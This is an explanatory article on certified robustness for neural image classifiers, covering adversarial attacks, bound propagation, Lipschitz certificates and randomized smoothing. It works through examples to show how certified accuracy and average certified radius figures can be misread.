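# Misreading certified robustness results for neural networks

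## What is a robustness certificate, and how is one computed?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's predicted class for one input stays the same for every other input within a stated distance of it. Researchers developed certificates, mostly for image classifiers, in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, and that make a model give a wrong output. Papers summarize the results for a whole test set as one percentage, called certified accuracy. Each proof behind that percentage covers only one network, one input, one way of measuring distance and one radius, so the percentage does not show that the network is robust, secure or correct in general, though it is easy to read it that way.

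### Adversarial examples and the defences that failed

The systematic study of adversarial examples began in 2013, when Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade a classifier by searching for a small harmful change to its input. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named it, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certificates.

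The search takes little computation because it uses the same kind of calculation as training. Training computes how the error changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights to lower the error. An attack does this with the image's pixels instead, adjusting them to raise the error. In the standard version, projected gradient descent, the attacker takes a small step that raises the error, moves the image back within the permitted distance if the step took it outside, and repeats this up to several hundred times.

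Many people proposed defences and reported high robustness against the attacks of the day, but the results did not hold up against later attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient that guides the attacker's search, for instance with a non-differentiable processing step or random changes to the input. This stalled the search but did not remove the adversarial examples. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, by using a smooth approximation of the non-differentiable step and averaging over the randomness.

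Defenders responded by testing "adaptive" attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on them. A more recent defence, "ensemble everything everywhere", kept 62% accuracy against a standard suite of attacks when tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tuned an attack to this defence and reduced its accuracy to 11% on a sample of 100 images. Attack results need checking too, since the first version of their attack had a bug that let the changes exceed the permitted size.

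Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly, is the main exception to this record. Athalye and colleagues' attacks left one such network with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and did not refute its inventors' claims. But as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the most anyone can say about such a network's prediction is that a specific attack failed to change it. Certificates were meant to end the cycle by ruling out every attack of a stated kind.

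### What a certificate proves

A proof needs a precise claim. Stability under small changes to the input is easy to define mathematically, but correct classification is not. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need a neural network.

Let f(x) be the class that the network predicts for input x, and let ‖x′ − x‖ be the distance between x and an altered input x′. The perturbation ball of radius ε around x contains every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. A certificate is a proof of this statement:

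for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The certified radius is the radius ε for which the proof holds. Within that radius, the guarantee holds for any attack algorithm, even if the attacker knows every weight of the network and has unlimited computing time. Assumptions about what an attacker can change, know and want make up a threat model. This one restricts only the size of the change, through the choice of distance and ε.

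Definitions differ slightly. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) includes the true label in its definition, so only a correctly classified input can have a certificate. Cohen and colleagues require only that the prediction be constant. Their definition is the practical one for a network in use, because nobody has the true label when the network makes its prediction.

The distance is nearly always an Lp norm. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ limit lets an attacker alter every pixel a little. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. In two dimensions, the L2, L∞ and L1 balls are a circle, a square and a diamond, respectively. A network can be stable on one ball but not on another of the same radius.

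A linear classifier shows how much this matters, because its exact radii come from a one-line formula. With two inputs, weights w = (3, 4) and offset b = −5, the classifier predicts the class from the sign of 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. At x = (3, 1) the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, which an attacker has to bring down to zero.

- In L2 the most efficient change points straight against w, and each unit of distance lowers the score by the length of w, which is √(9 + 16) = 5. The radius is 8/5 = 1.6.
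- In L∞ the attacker lowers both inputs by the same amount t, and the score falls by 3t + 4t = 7t. The radius is 8/7 ≈ 1.14.
- In L1 the attacker has a total budget and spends all of it on x₂, where it buys most. Each unit lowers the score by 4, and the radius is 8/4 = 2.

So the same classifier has a radius of 1.14, 1.6 or 2 at the same point, depending on the norm, and a radius can't be interpreted unless the norm is given.

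Deep networks have no such formula, so a program has to compute the certificate. A certifier is any program that issues certificates, and a verifier is a certifier that returns yes, no or unknown for a radius given in advance. A certifier is sound if it never certifies an input whose prediction can change within the ball. A verifier is complete if it proves every robustness claim that is true. Neither property implies the other, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless, and one that always returned "yes" would certify every true claim but also every false one.

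A certificate is a proof only if the method that produces it is sound. Completeness affects how many robust inputs a method can certify, and most practical certifiers lack it. The word "exact" can confuse readers because Cohen and colleagues use it for complete methods, whereas Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use it for methods whose guarantee involves no probability, including ones that are far from complete.

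### Bound propagation

Most certifiers work with the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. If the margin stays above zero throughout the ball, the prediction cannot change. The certifier therefore tries to find the smallest margin in the ball, or at least a lower bound on it.

Bound propagation finds such a number by pushing the entire ball through the network, one layer at a time. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every value. Suppose a layer computes Wz + b and each entry of z lies between l and u. The smallest possible output combines positive weights with lower limits and negative weights with upper limits. Writing W⁺ for the positive weights and W⁻ for the negative ones, the new limits are

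lower: W⁺l + W⁻u + b, upper: W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

The next step is the activation function, usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the certifier applies it to both limits.

Here is a network small enough to do by hand. Its margin is

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1.5,

and at the input (1, 0) this is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. Under L∞ with radius ε, x₁ lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and x₂ between −ε and ε. The smallest value of x₁ − x₂ is therefore (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε, and x₁ + x₂ has the same minimum. Adding the two and subtracting 1.5 gives a lower limit for the margin of 0.5 − 4ε. That is positive for any ε below 0.125, and the interval method certifies any such radius.

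The true limit is twice as large. As long as ε is below 0.5, both ReLUs receive positive numbers and leave them unchanged, so the margin is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 1.5 = 2x₁ − 1.5. Its minimum over the ball is 0.5 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.25. The interval method gives a smaller limit because it bounds the two neurons separately. It uses x₂ = ε to minimize x₁ − x₂ and x₂ = −ε to minimize x₁ + x₂, but no single input has both values.

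For ε = 0.2, the network is robust, but the interval certifier returns "unknown". This is expected because the method is sound but incomplete. A certified radius is a lower bound on the true radius, so a small certified radius may be due to a fragile network or a crude certifier.

Linear relaxation is a tighter kind of bound propagation. It carries linear expressions in the inputs through the layers instead of bare numbers, so the +x₂ and −x₂ in the example cancel and the method certifies every radius up to 0.25. The bounds become loose again when a ReLU is unstable, meaning that its input can be positive or negative within the ball. The certifier then has to bound the ReLU's bent graph above and below with straight lines. If the input ranges from −1 to 3, the usual upper line gives 0.75 at input zero, where the true output is 0. Such errors build up from layer to layer, and Li and colleagues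 judged that the method could certify nothing of substance in networks of more than about ten layers.

### Why exact verification is hard

Splitting each unstable ReLU into two cases would remove the slack. In one case, its input is negative and its output is zero; in the other, it passes its input on unchanged. Once a case is fixed for every unstable ReLU, the network is linear, and a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, finds the exact minimum of the margin. But the number of combinations doubles with every unstable neuron, so 30 unstable neurons give about a billion. The leading complete verifiers use branch and bound, which starts with bounds that are quick to compute and splits a neuron only where those bounds are inconclusive.

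Nobody expects a method to avoid this growth in every case, because deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-complete. The network is robust if the answer is "no". No one has an efficient general algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and an efficient algorithm for one would solve them all. Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*.

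The problem is in NP because one can guess, for each ReLU, which of its two cases applies, and then solve the linear program that remains. If a bad input exists, some guess leads to it, and each guess can be checked quickly. The problem is also as hard as anything in NP, because a network can encode 3SAT, the logic puzzle of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part conditions. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" is 1 − x, and "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which is 0 when all three are 0 and 1 otherwise. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the sum of these values can equal the number of conditions. Because the inputs are real numbers, the network also needs a part that forces each one to be 0 or 1, and in the original proof this part did not constrain them tightly enough.

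Sälzer and Lange proved that the hardness remains even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Smooth activation functions make the problem at least as hard, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). Li and colleagues report a proof that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee that it will certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius on every network.

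These are worst-case results, and verification is easier in practice. In the same survey, complete verifiers could handle networks of up to about 100,000 neurons within several minutes if the networks had been trained to be easy to verify. For other networks, the limit was about 10,000 neurons in roughly six layers. These sizes are enough for a small aircraft controller but well short of a large image model.

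### Lipschitz certificates

The Lipschitz approach avoids tracing the ball through the network. It needs one number, the Lipschitz constant L, which is an upper limit on how much the network's scores can change per unit of change in the input. If the vector of class scores moves by at most L times the L2 size of the change, then the difference between two scores moves by at most √2 times that, because one score can fall while the other rises. The margin therefore cannot reach zero until the change has size

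radius = margin / (L√2).

With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.5/1.414 ≈ 0.35. Computing a certificate takes one forward pass, because an ordinary run of the network gives the margin.

A good certificate needs a value of L close to the network's true Lipschitz constant. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, note that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard, so this approach runs into the same difficulty as exact verification. The product of the layers' constants is easier to compute and gives an upper bound. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector, and for ReLU it is 1.

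In the small network above, each of the two layers stretches distances by at most √2, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 2 for the margin. Because this constant applies to the margin itself, the extra factor of √2 is not needed, and the L2 radius is 0.5/2 = 0.25. This radius is exact because the first layer combines a rotation with a uniform stretch, so multiplying the layers' constants does not overestimate how much the margin can change. In an ordinary trained network, the directions that successive layers stretch most do not line up, so the product is far too large and the certified radii are close to zero.

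For this reason, people who want Lipschitz certificates design the network to make them possible. They force each weight matrix to behave like a rotation, so that every layer has Lipschitz constant 1, and train with a loss that rewards wide margins. A confident score doesn't indicate robustness unless the network's constant is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. A standard 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with constant 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

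Certifying a network through its Lipschitz constant limits the choice of architecture. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, use attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply the input by itself. Replacements for these layers exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

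### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing takes the network as a black box and builds a different classifier from it. The new classifier adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input, many times over, runs the original network on every noisy copy and returns the class that wins the most votes. Cohen and colleagues proved the radius that is now standard for this construction. If the winning class has probability at least p under the noise, the smoothed prediction is constant within the L2 radius

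R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.64.

Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily when δ is small compared with σ. This overlap limits how many votes the winner can lose. Among all networks that give the winner probability p at the original point, the one that loses most has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. For that network, the winner's probability drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. In the example, a change of size 0.3 could lower the probability from 0.9 to about 0.75, and a change of size 0.64 could lower it to one half, where the winner can lose the vote. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no larger radius follows from p alone, since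 the network could always be the one with the flat boundary.

The method is attractive mainly because its proof assumes nothing about the original network. Brau and colleagues point out that it is effectively a Lipschitz certificate, because averaging over the noise makes Φ⁻¹(p) change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the original network.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it. In Cohen and colleagues' procedure, the certifier guesses the winning class from 100 noisy copies of the input. It then uses another 100,000 copies to compute a lower confidence bound on that class's probability, and uses this bound as p in the formula. If the bound is one half or less, the certifier abstains. Because the bound comes from a sample, the certificate has a chance of being wrong, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1%. Sampling also limits the radius,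 because even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the guessed class, the bound stays just below 1 and R stays a little below 4σ.

The formula with p alone pessimistically assumes that every vote the winner does not get goes to a single rival. The fuller formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's probability. If the winner has 45% and the runner-up 20%, the short formula certifies nothing, while the fuller one gives a radius of about 0.18 at σ = 0.5. Delattre and colleagues warn that the fuller formula requires valid confidence bounds on several classes at once, and that earlier work had got this wrong.

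The certificate applies to the voting classifier, not to the network inside it. If someone certifies the smoothed version and then deploys the bare network, perhaps to save time, the certificate no longer applies.

### What each method costs

| Method | Work per input | Demands on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Complete verification | Exponential in the worst case; minutes on favourable networks | Mainly feed-forward ReLU networks of moderate size |
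| Interval bounds | A few times an ordinary run | Training with the same bounds, or the result is trivial |
| Linear relaxation | Grows with the cube of the layer width | Limited depth; each new layer type needs its own bounds |
| Lipschitz | One ordinary run | Special layers, wide-margin training, no standard attention |
| Randomized smoothing | About 100,000 runs | Any architecture, but training on noisy inputs |

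Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image with smoothing on a 2018-era graphics card, and 110 seconds for each image from ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-sized photographs in a thousand classes. Predicting without certifying is much faster, at 0.15 seconds for a vote of 100 noisy copies, but with so few votes the classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet images. Each new input needs its own computation, in use as well as in testing.

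The last column of the table matters as much as the middle one because a network trained for one kind of certificate usually does badly under another, as Li and colleagues found. A network that classifies noisy inputs accurately may have many unstable neurons, and one trained for interval bounds has not been trained on noise. A low certified figure can therefore mean that someone used the wrong certifier for the network.

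Their survey's conclusion that only smoothing could scale to ImageNet no longer holds. Brau and colleagues cite work from 2026 that scales Lipschitz-bounded networks to a billion parameters. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence combines scale, proof and practical robustness across the attacks that matter for deployed models handling both images and text.

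### What a proof adds to any number of attacks

Athalye and colleagues describe an asymmetry between an attacker, who needs to find only one successful attack, and a defender, who has to show that none exists. Testing cannot show this because there are too many images to try. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If an attacker may raise or lower each of them by one, the ball contains up to 3³⁰⁷² images, which is more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵. An attack that tries a million of them covers a negligible fraction, and its search method may get stuck and miss the images that would succeed. A certificate covers every image in the ball, including those that only a future attack would find.

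A successful attack proves that the true radius is smaller than the change it used, and a certificate proves that the true radius is at least as large as the radius it covers. In the small network above, an attack succeeds once ε exceeds 0.25, and interval bounds certify every ε below 0.125. Between those values, every attack fails and the interval certifier returns "unknown", but neither result proves that the network is robust there. The linear bounds prove that it is, for every input in the ball.

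## What does a certified accuracy figure count?

Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a certifier proves that the prediction is constant throughout the ball of radius ε around the input. The figure never rises as ε grows, and at ε = 0 it equals clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly.

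What people usually want to know is the robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs on which the network is right and really is stable within the ball. Brau and colleagues point out that certified accuracy is only a lower bound on it, because a network can be stable on an input without anyone being able to prove it. Attacks provide an upper bound. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a particular set of attacks, and a better attack may lower it. So for one network, one norm, one radius and one set of test images,

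certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

The bounds hold for the images in the test set. Applying them to new images of the same kind adds sampling error. A certified accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points when measured on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and about 2.5 points when measured on a random sample of 1,000.

The choice of test images can matter more than their number. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports 14.1% certified accuracy on a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, averaged over six training runs. One of those six networks scored 5.6% on the first 500 test images. The score on a random sample of 500 would rarely be off by more than three points, so the first 500 images are evidently harder than the rest. On TinyImageNet, the first 500 were easier, and the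 certified accuracy on them (32.6%) is higher than the same network's empirical accuracy on the whole test set (32.3%), which would be impossible if both figures covered the same images.

### A current result, image by image

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) scaled Lipschitz-bounded networks up to two billion parameters. The paper's largest CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 92.7%. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at an L2 radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

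A Lipschitz certificate gives a radius for each image, so an image with a proof at 108/255 also has one at the two smaller radii. The four percentages therefore divide every 1,000 test images into five groups.

| Prediction and certified radius | Images per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Right, 108/255 or more | 558 |
| Right, from 72/255 up to 108/255 | 128 |
| Right, from 36/255 up to 72/255 | 131 |
| Right, below 36/255 | 110 |
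| Wrong | 73 |

At radius 36/255, the network classifies about 927 of the 1,000 images correctly, and 817 of those have a certificate. Of the other 183 images, the network gets 73 wrong without any attacker, and nobody has a proof either way for the remaining 110. A certified accuracy of 81.7% therefore doesn't mean that an attacker can break the other 18.3%. The certifier succeeds on 817 of the 927 correct predictions, or 88%. Wrong predictions can have certificates too, but certified accuracy leaves them out.

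On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two radii. The network for radius 36/255 has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at that radius. The network for radius 1 has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Out of 1,000 unaltered images, the radius 1 network misclassifies 590, classifies 186 correctly without a certificate at that radius, and classifies 224 correctly with one. Quoting the 57.0% alongside the 22.4% is misleading because they come from different networks. Certified accuracy also depends on the number of classes. A one-billion-parameter version had 21.1% certified accuracy at radius 1 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and 30.0% in an experiment with a random 400 of them.

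The network with the highest certified accuracy can change with the radius. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained without extra data, LipNeXt with 256 million parameters has higher certified accuracy than the 64-million version at 36/255 (73.2% versus 71.2%), but lower at 108/255 (43.3% versus 45.9%). An older design called AOL is more accurate than both at 108/255, with 49.0%, although its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

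### "Uncertified" does not mean "attackable"

A certifier can fail to certify an image that has no adversarial example, as interval bounds did in the previous section. How often this happens depends heavily on the network's training.

De Palma tested a CIFAR-10 network that had only had adversarial training. With an L∞ limit of 2/255, it classified 73.26% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to ten minutes per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report a similar result for their own network. It kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, and they list its certified accuracy as approximately zero. That figure is based on ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. A complete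 verifier with unlimited time would settle every image, so figures like these partly reflect the time limit.

Certified training, which builds a certifier's bounds into the training objective, produces networks that are much easier to verify. At the larger L∞ radius of 8/255, Melis and colleagues report 53.69% clean accuracy, 36.69% under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified for a network trained this way. Out of every 1,000 images, the network misclassifies 463 without any attack, AutoAttack breaks another 170, and the certifier proves 358 robust. That leaves nine undecided, so almost all the correctly classified images that this network lacks a proof for can be attacked successfully.

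The certified network's teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, had higher clean accuracy (73.55%) and higher accuracy under AutoAttack (41.99%). The teacher may well be more robust, but nobody can prove it, because it has almost no certificates. Its robust accuracy could lie anywhere between about zero and 42%, while the certified network's lies between 35.8% and 36.7%.

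Hu and colleagues report no attacks on LipNeXt, so their results do not show how many of the 110 uncertified images an attacker could make it misclassify.

### Certified and empirical records

Researchers often test CIFAR-10 networks at an L∞ radius of 8/255. In Melis and colleagues' June 2026 comparison at that radius, SortNet, an architecture with Lipschitz constant 1, has the highest certified accuracy, at 40.39%. The best network with ordinary ReLU activations is their own, at 35.84%. The comparison omits SortNet-like networks trained on artificially generated images. De Palma notes that such images help these networks, so the actual record is probably somewhat higher.

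Brau and colleagues report that the best empirical robust accuracy is about 74%, which Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024. That is roughly 34 points above SortNet's certified accuracy, but the two figures come from different networks, so the gap does not measure the share of images that are robust but unproved. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their network on 300 million images generated by a diffusion model. SortNet's clean accuracy is only 54.84%, so it would still be 19 points behind even if every correct prediction were certified. A large part of the gap is the accuracy that researchers give up to make a network's robustness provable.

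A better attack can still lower the 74% figure, but not the 40% figure if the proofs are valid. Someone who needs the network most likely to withstand today's attacks would choose the one with 74%, but getting a figure that will hold against future attacks means accepting about 40%.

### Which figures can be compared?

Two certified accuracies are comparable only if they use the same dataset, norm and radius. Even then, they may differ in training data, network size or the kind of proof. The table lists the main figures so far, along with one for randomized smoothing on ImageNet from *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025).

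| Network | Test | Extra training images | Accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | CIFAR-10, L2, 36/255 | Generated | 81.7% | Deterministic proof |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | CIFAR-10, L2, 36/255 | None | 73.2% | Deterministic proof |
| SortNet | CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | None | 40.4% | Deterministic proof |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | Generated | About 74% | None |
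| LipNeXt, 2 billion | ImageNet, L2, 1 | None | 22.4% | Deterministic proof |
| Smoothed network | ImageNet, L2, 1 | None | 44.0% | Proof with a 0.1% chance of error per image |

LipNeXt's 81.7% and SortNet's 40.4% cover different sets of attacks, so they do not show which network is more robust. LipNeXt's L2 limit lets an attacker change a single value by 36/255. SortNet's L∞ limit caps each change at 8/255 but lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by that much at once, which would exceed the L2 limit. A certificate under one limit therefore does not imply a certificate under the other.

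Extra training data can make progress look faster than it is. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the best earlier network, BRONet, has 70.6% certified accuracy at 36/255 without generated images. LipNeXt has 81.7%, about 11 points more, but it uses generated images. BRONet reaches 78.3% when it uses them too, and LipNeXt has more than seven times as many parameters. When the networks are similar in size and neither uses generated images, LipNeXt leads by 0.6 points. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than most new methods add.

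On ImageNet, at radius 1 in the same norm, smoothing scores about twice as high as LipNeXt. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists a similar figure for smoothing, 45.0%, and reports that methods using a diffusion model score higher. But Hu and colleagues say that smoothing takes so much computation that most tests of it have used 1,000 images or fewer. They also argue that even a 0.1% error rate is too high for security-critical uses. Someone who can accept that error rate and the amount of computation has good reason to prefer smoothing here.

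Even when all of this matches, small differences between methods are hard to interpret. De Palma's training method gave 64.60% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 2/255 in the original work, but 59.80% when Melis and colleagues reran it with their own teacher network and settings. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow this 4.8-point difference, which is several times larger than the half-point by which their own method beats De Palma's original figure.

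### Why the average certified radius misleads

Certified accuracy at one radius does not measure how far certificates extend beyond that radius. Many papers on randomized smoothing therefore also report the average certified radius, the mean radius over the test set with wrong predictions counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

Sun and colleagues proved that a useless classifier can make this average as large as anyone likes. Their classifier returns the most common class in the test set, whatever the input. With K classes, it is right on at least 1/K of the images. Adding noise never changes its answer, so all N noisy copies vote for the same class. If the certifier allows a chance α of error, its lower confidence bound on the winner's probability is the p for which pᴺ = α, or α^(1/N). Putting this into the smoothing formula from the previous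 section gives

average certified radius ≥ (σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹ of it grows without limit, so the average eventually passes any chosen number.

The average grows very slowly with the number of copies. With ten classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the usual 100,000 copies give the constant classifier an average of 0.38, and reaching 1 would take about 10²⁴ copies. But 0.38 is already close to the 0.53 that Sun and colleagues report for a real CIFAR-10 network with standard noise training at the same σ. Raising σ inflates the average without requiring more copies, because noise has no effect on a constant classifier. At σ = 3 its average is 1.14, above the highest value they report for any network trained on CIFAR-10, which is 0.844 at σ = 1.

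These certificates are all valid, since the prediction never changes. But the average is misleading because very large radii on one class can make up for failure on the other nine. Certified accuracy does not have this weakness. On CIFAR-10, the constant classifier's certified accuracy would be 10% at every radius that can be certified.

The ranking can also depend on how many noisy copies the certifier draws. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers at σ = 1. One is the constant classifier on two equally common classes, and the other gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on every image.

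| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | Right on every image, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The lead changes twice as the number of copies grows, and beyond 200 copies the constant classifier stays ahead. The useful classifier's radius cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, however many copies the certifier draws. At 100,000 copies, the constant classifier's average radius is 1.9.

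The cause is that Φ⁻¹ becomes very steep near 1. At σ = 1, raising the top class's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image lengthens the image's certified radius from 2.3 to 3.0. That adds as much to the average radius as raising the right class's probability from 0 to 0.76 on another image. Raising it only to 0.49 adds nothing, because the certifier abstains below one half.

### Which images lose out

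A real network can have a milder version of the constant classifier's fault. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracy of smoothed CIFAR-10 networks for each class. With σ = 0.12, the network was right on 67% of cats and 92% of cars. With σ = 1, it was right on 22% of cats and 68% of ships. Yet the average certified radius of the correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.07, so someone who saw only that average would think the network had improved. The per-class figures are plain accuracies, but certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so for cats at σ = 1 it cannot be higher than 22% at any radius.

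Mohapatra and colleagues trace the imbalance to the geometry of the classes. Suppose one class occupies a ball and another surrounds it. Near the edge of the ball, most noisy copies of an input land outside, so the surrounding class wins the vote and the region assigned to the inner class shrinks. The effect is strong in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so Gaussian noise typically moves it by about σ√3072, or 55σ. Once σ exceeds about 1/55 of the ball's radius, the surrounding class wins even at the centre, and the inner class disappears.

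Training on noisy images reduces the problem but does not remove it. The networks that kept 22% accuracy on cats were trained this way. When Mohapatra and colleagues applied smoothing with σ = 0.5 to a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, accuracy fell to 0% on at least eight of the ten classes and was 98% on the best class.

Sun and colleagues later found a similar imbalance between easy and hard images. They compared standard noise training with five methods that researchers had designed to improve on it. All five raised the average certified radius, and all five lowered the network's accuracy under noise on hard images. To test whether neglecting hard images was enough to raise the average, they built a method that does so on purpose. Partway through training it discards the images that the network finds hardest, and it then concentrates on the easiest of the rest. This gave the highest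 average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels tested. At σ = 0.5 it discarded a fifth of the training images, with these results:

| | Standard noise training | Hard images discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Average certified radius | 0.562 | 0.760 |
| Clean accuracy | 68.7% | 59.3% |
| Certified accuracy at 0.25 | 57.6% | 54.8% |
| Certified accuracy at 0.5 | 45.7% | 49.6% |
| Certified accuracy at 1.0 | 23.7% | 38.9% |
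| Certified accuracy at 1.5 | 9.4% | 29.0% |

The average certified radius rose by a third, while the network got about 94 more images wrong in every 1,000. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the network is used. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress at large radii, but they give the example of a face recognition system that scores well on average and never learns certain difficult faces. In their survey of smoothing papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024, ten papers introduced a customized model and claimed the best results to date. Seven of those ten based the claim on the average certified radius, even though certified accuracy had not improved at every radius.

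## How large a change does a certified radius cover?

Certified radii are small when expressed as changes to an image. Image files typically store each value as a level from 0 to 255. On that scale, an L2 radius of 36/255 (0.141) on CIFAR-10 covers a change of about two-thirds of a level to each of the 3,072 values, or a change of 36 levels to a single value.

### From radius to pixel levels

If an attacker changes k values by t levels each, the L2 size of the change is √(k·t²), or t√k levels. Setting this equal to 36 gives the combinations of k and t that reach the limit.

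| Values changed | Largest change to each, in levels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36 |
| 3 (one whole pixel) | 20.8 |
| 20 | 8 |
| 1,296 | 1 |
| 3,072 (the whole image) | 0.65 |

Image files store whole numbers, so they can't record a change of 0.65 of a level. The most widespread change that fits the budget is one level on 1,296 values, or 42% of the values in the image. A viewer would be very unlikely to notice it.

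On ImageNet, with 150,528 values per image, a radius of 1 covers changing every value by up to 0.66 of a level on the 0 to 255 scale. It does not cover a single pixel turning from black to white, because that changes three values by the full range, from 0 to 1, and so has size √3, or 1.73.

Even a small certified radius rules out attacks that work on ordinary networks. The standard CIFAR-10 network in Brau and colleagues' comparison lost its whole margin within a distance of about 0.07, which is half of 36/255. But Cullen and colleagues point out that many certified radii are so small that imperceptible adversarial changes may exist just outside them.

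### Units and image size

A radius of 0.141 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1 is the same as a radius of 36 on pixels from 0 to 255. Many programs standardize their inputs, which means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the same radius becomes 0.565, and a reader who assumes this is on the 0–1 scale overestimates the radius fourfold. If the three colours have different standard deviations, a single radius in standardized values also allows larger changes to some colours than to others. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) avoids the problem by stating that its distances assume pixels from 0 to 1 and images of 3 × 224 × 224 values.

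Image size matters as well. A 224×224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image, so the same L2 radius, spread evenly over all the values, changes each one by a seventh as much (1/√49). A radius of 1 on ImageNet is about seven times as large as 36/255 on CIFAR-10, but it allows almost the same change per value.

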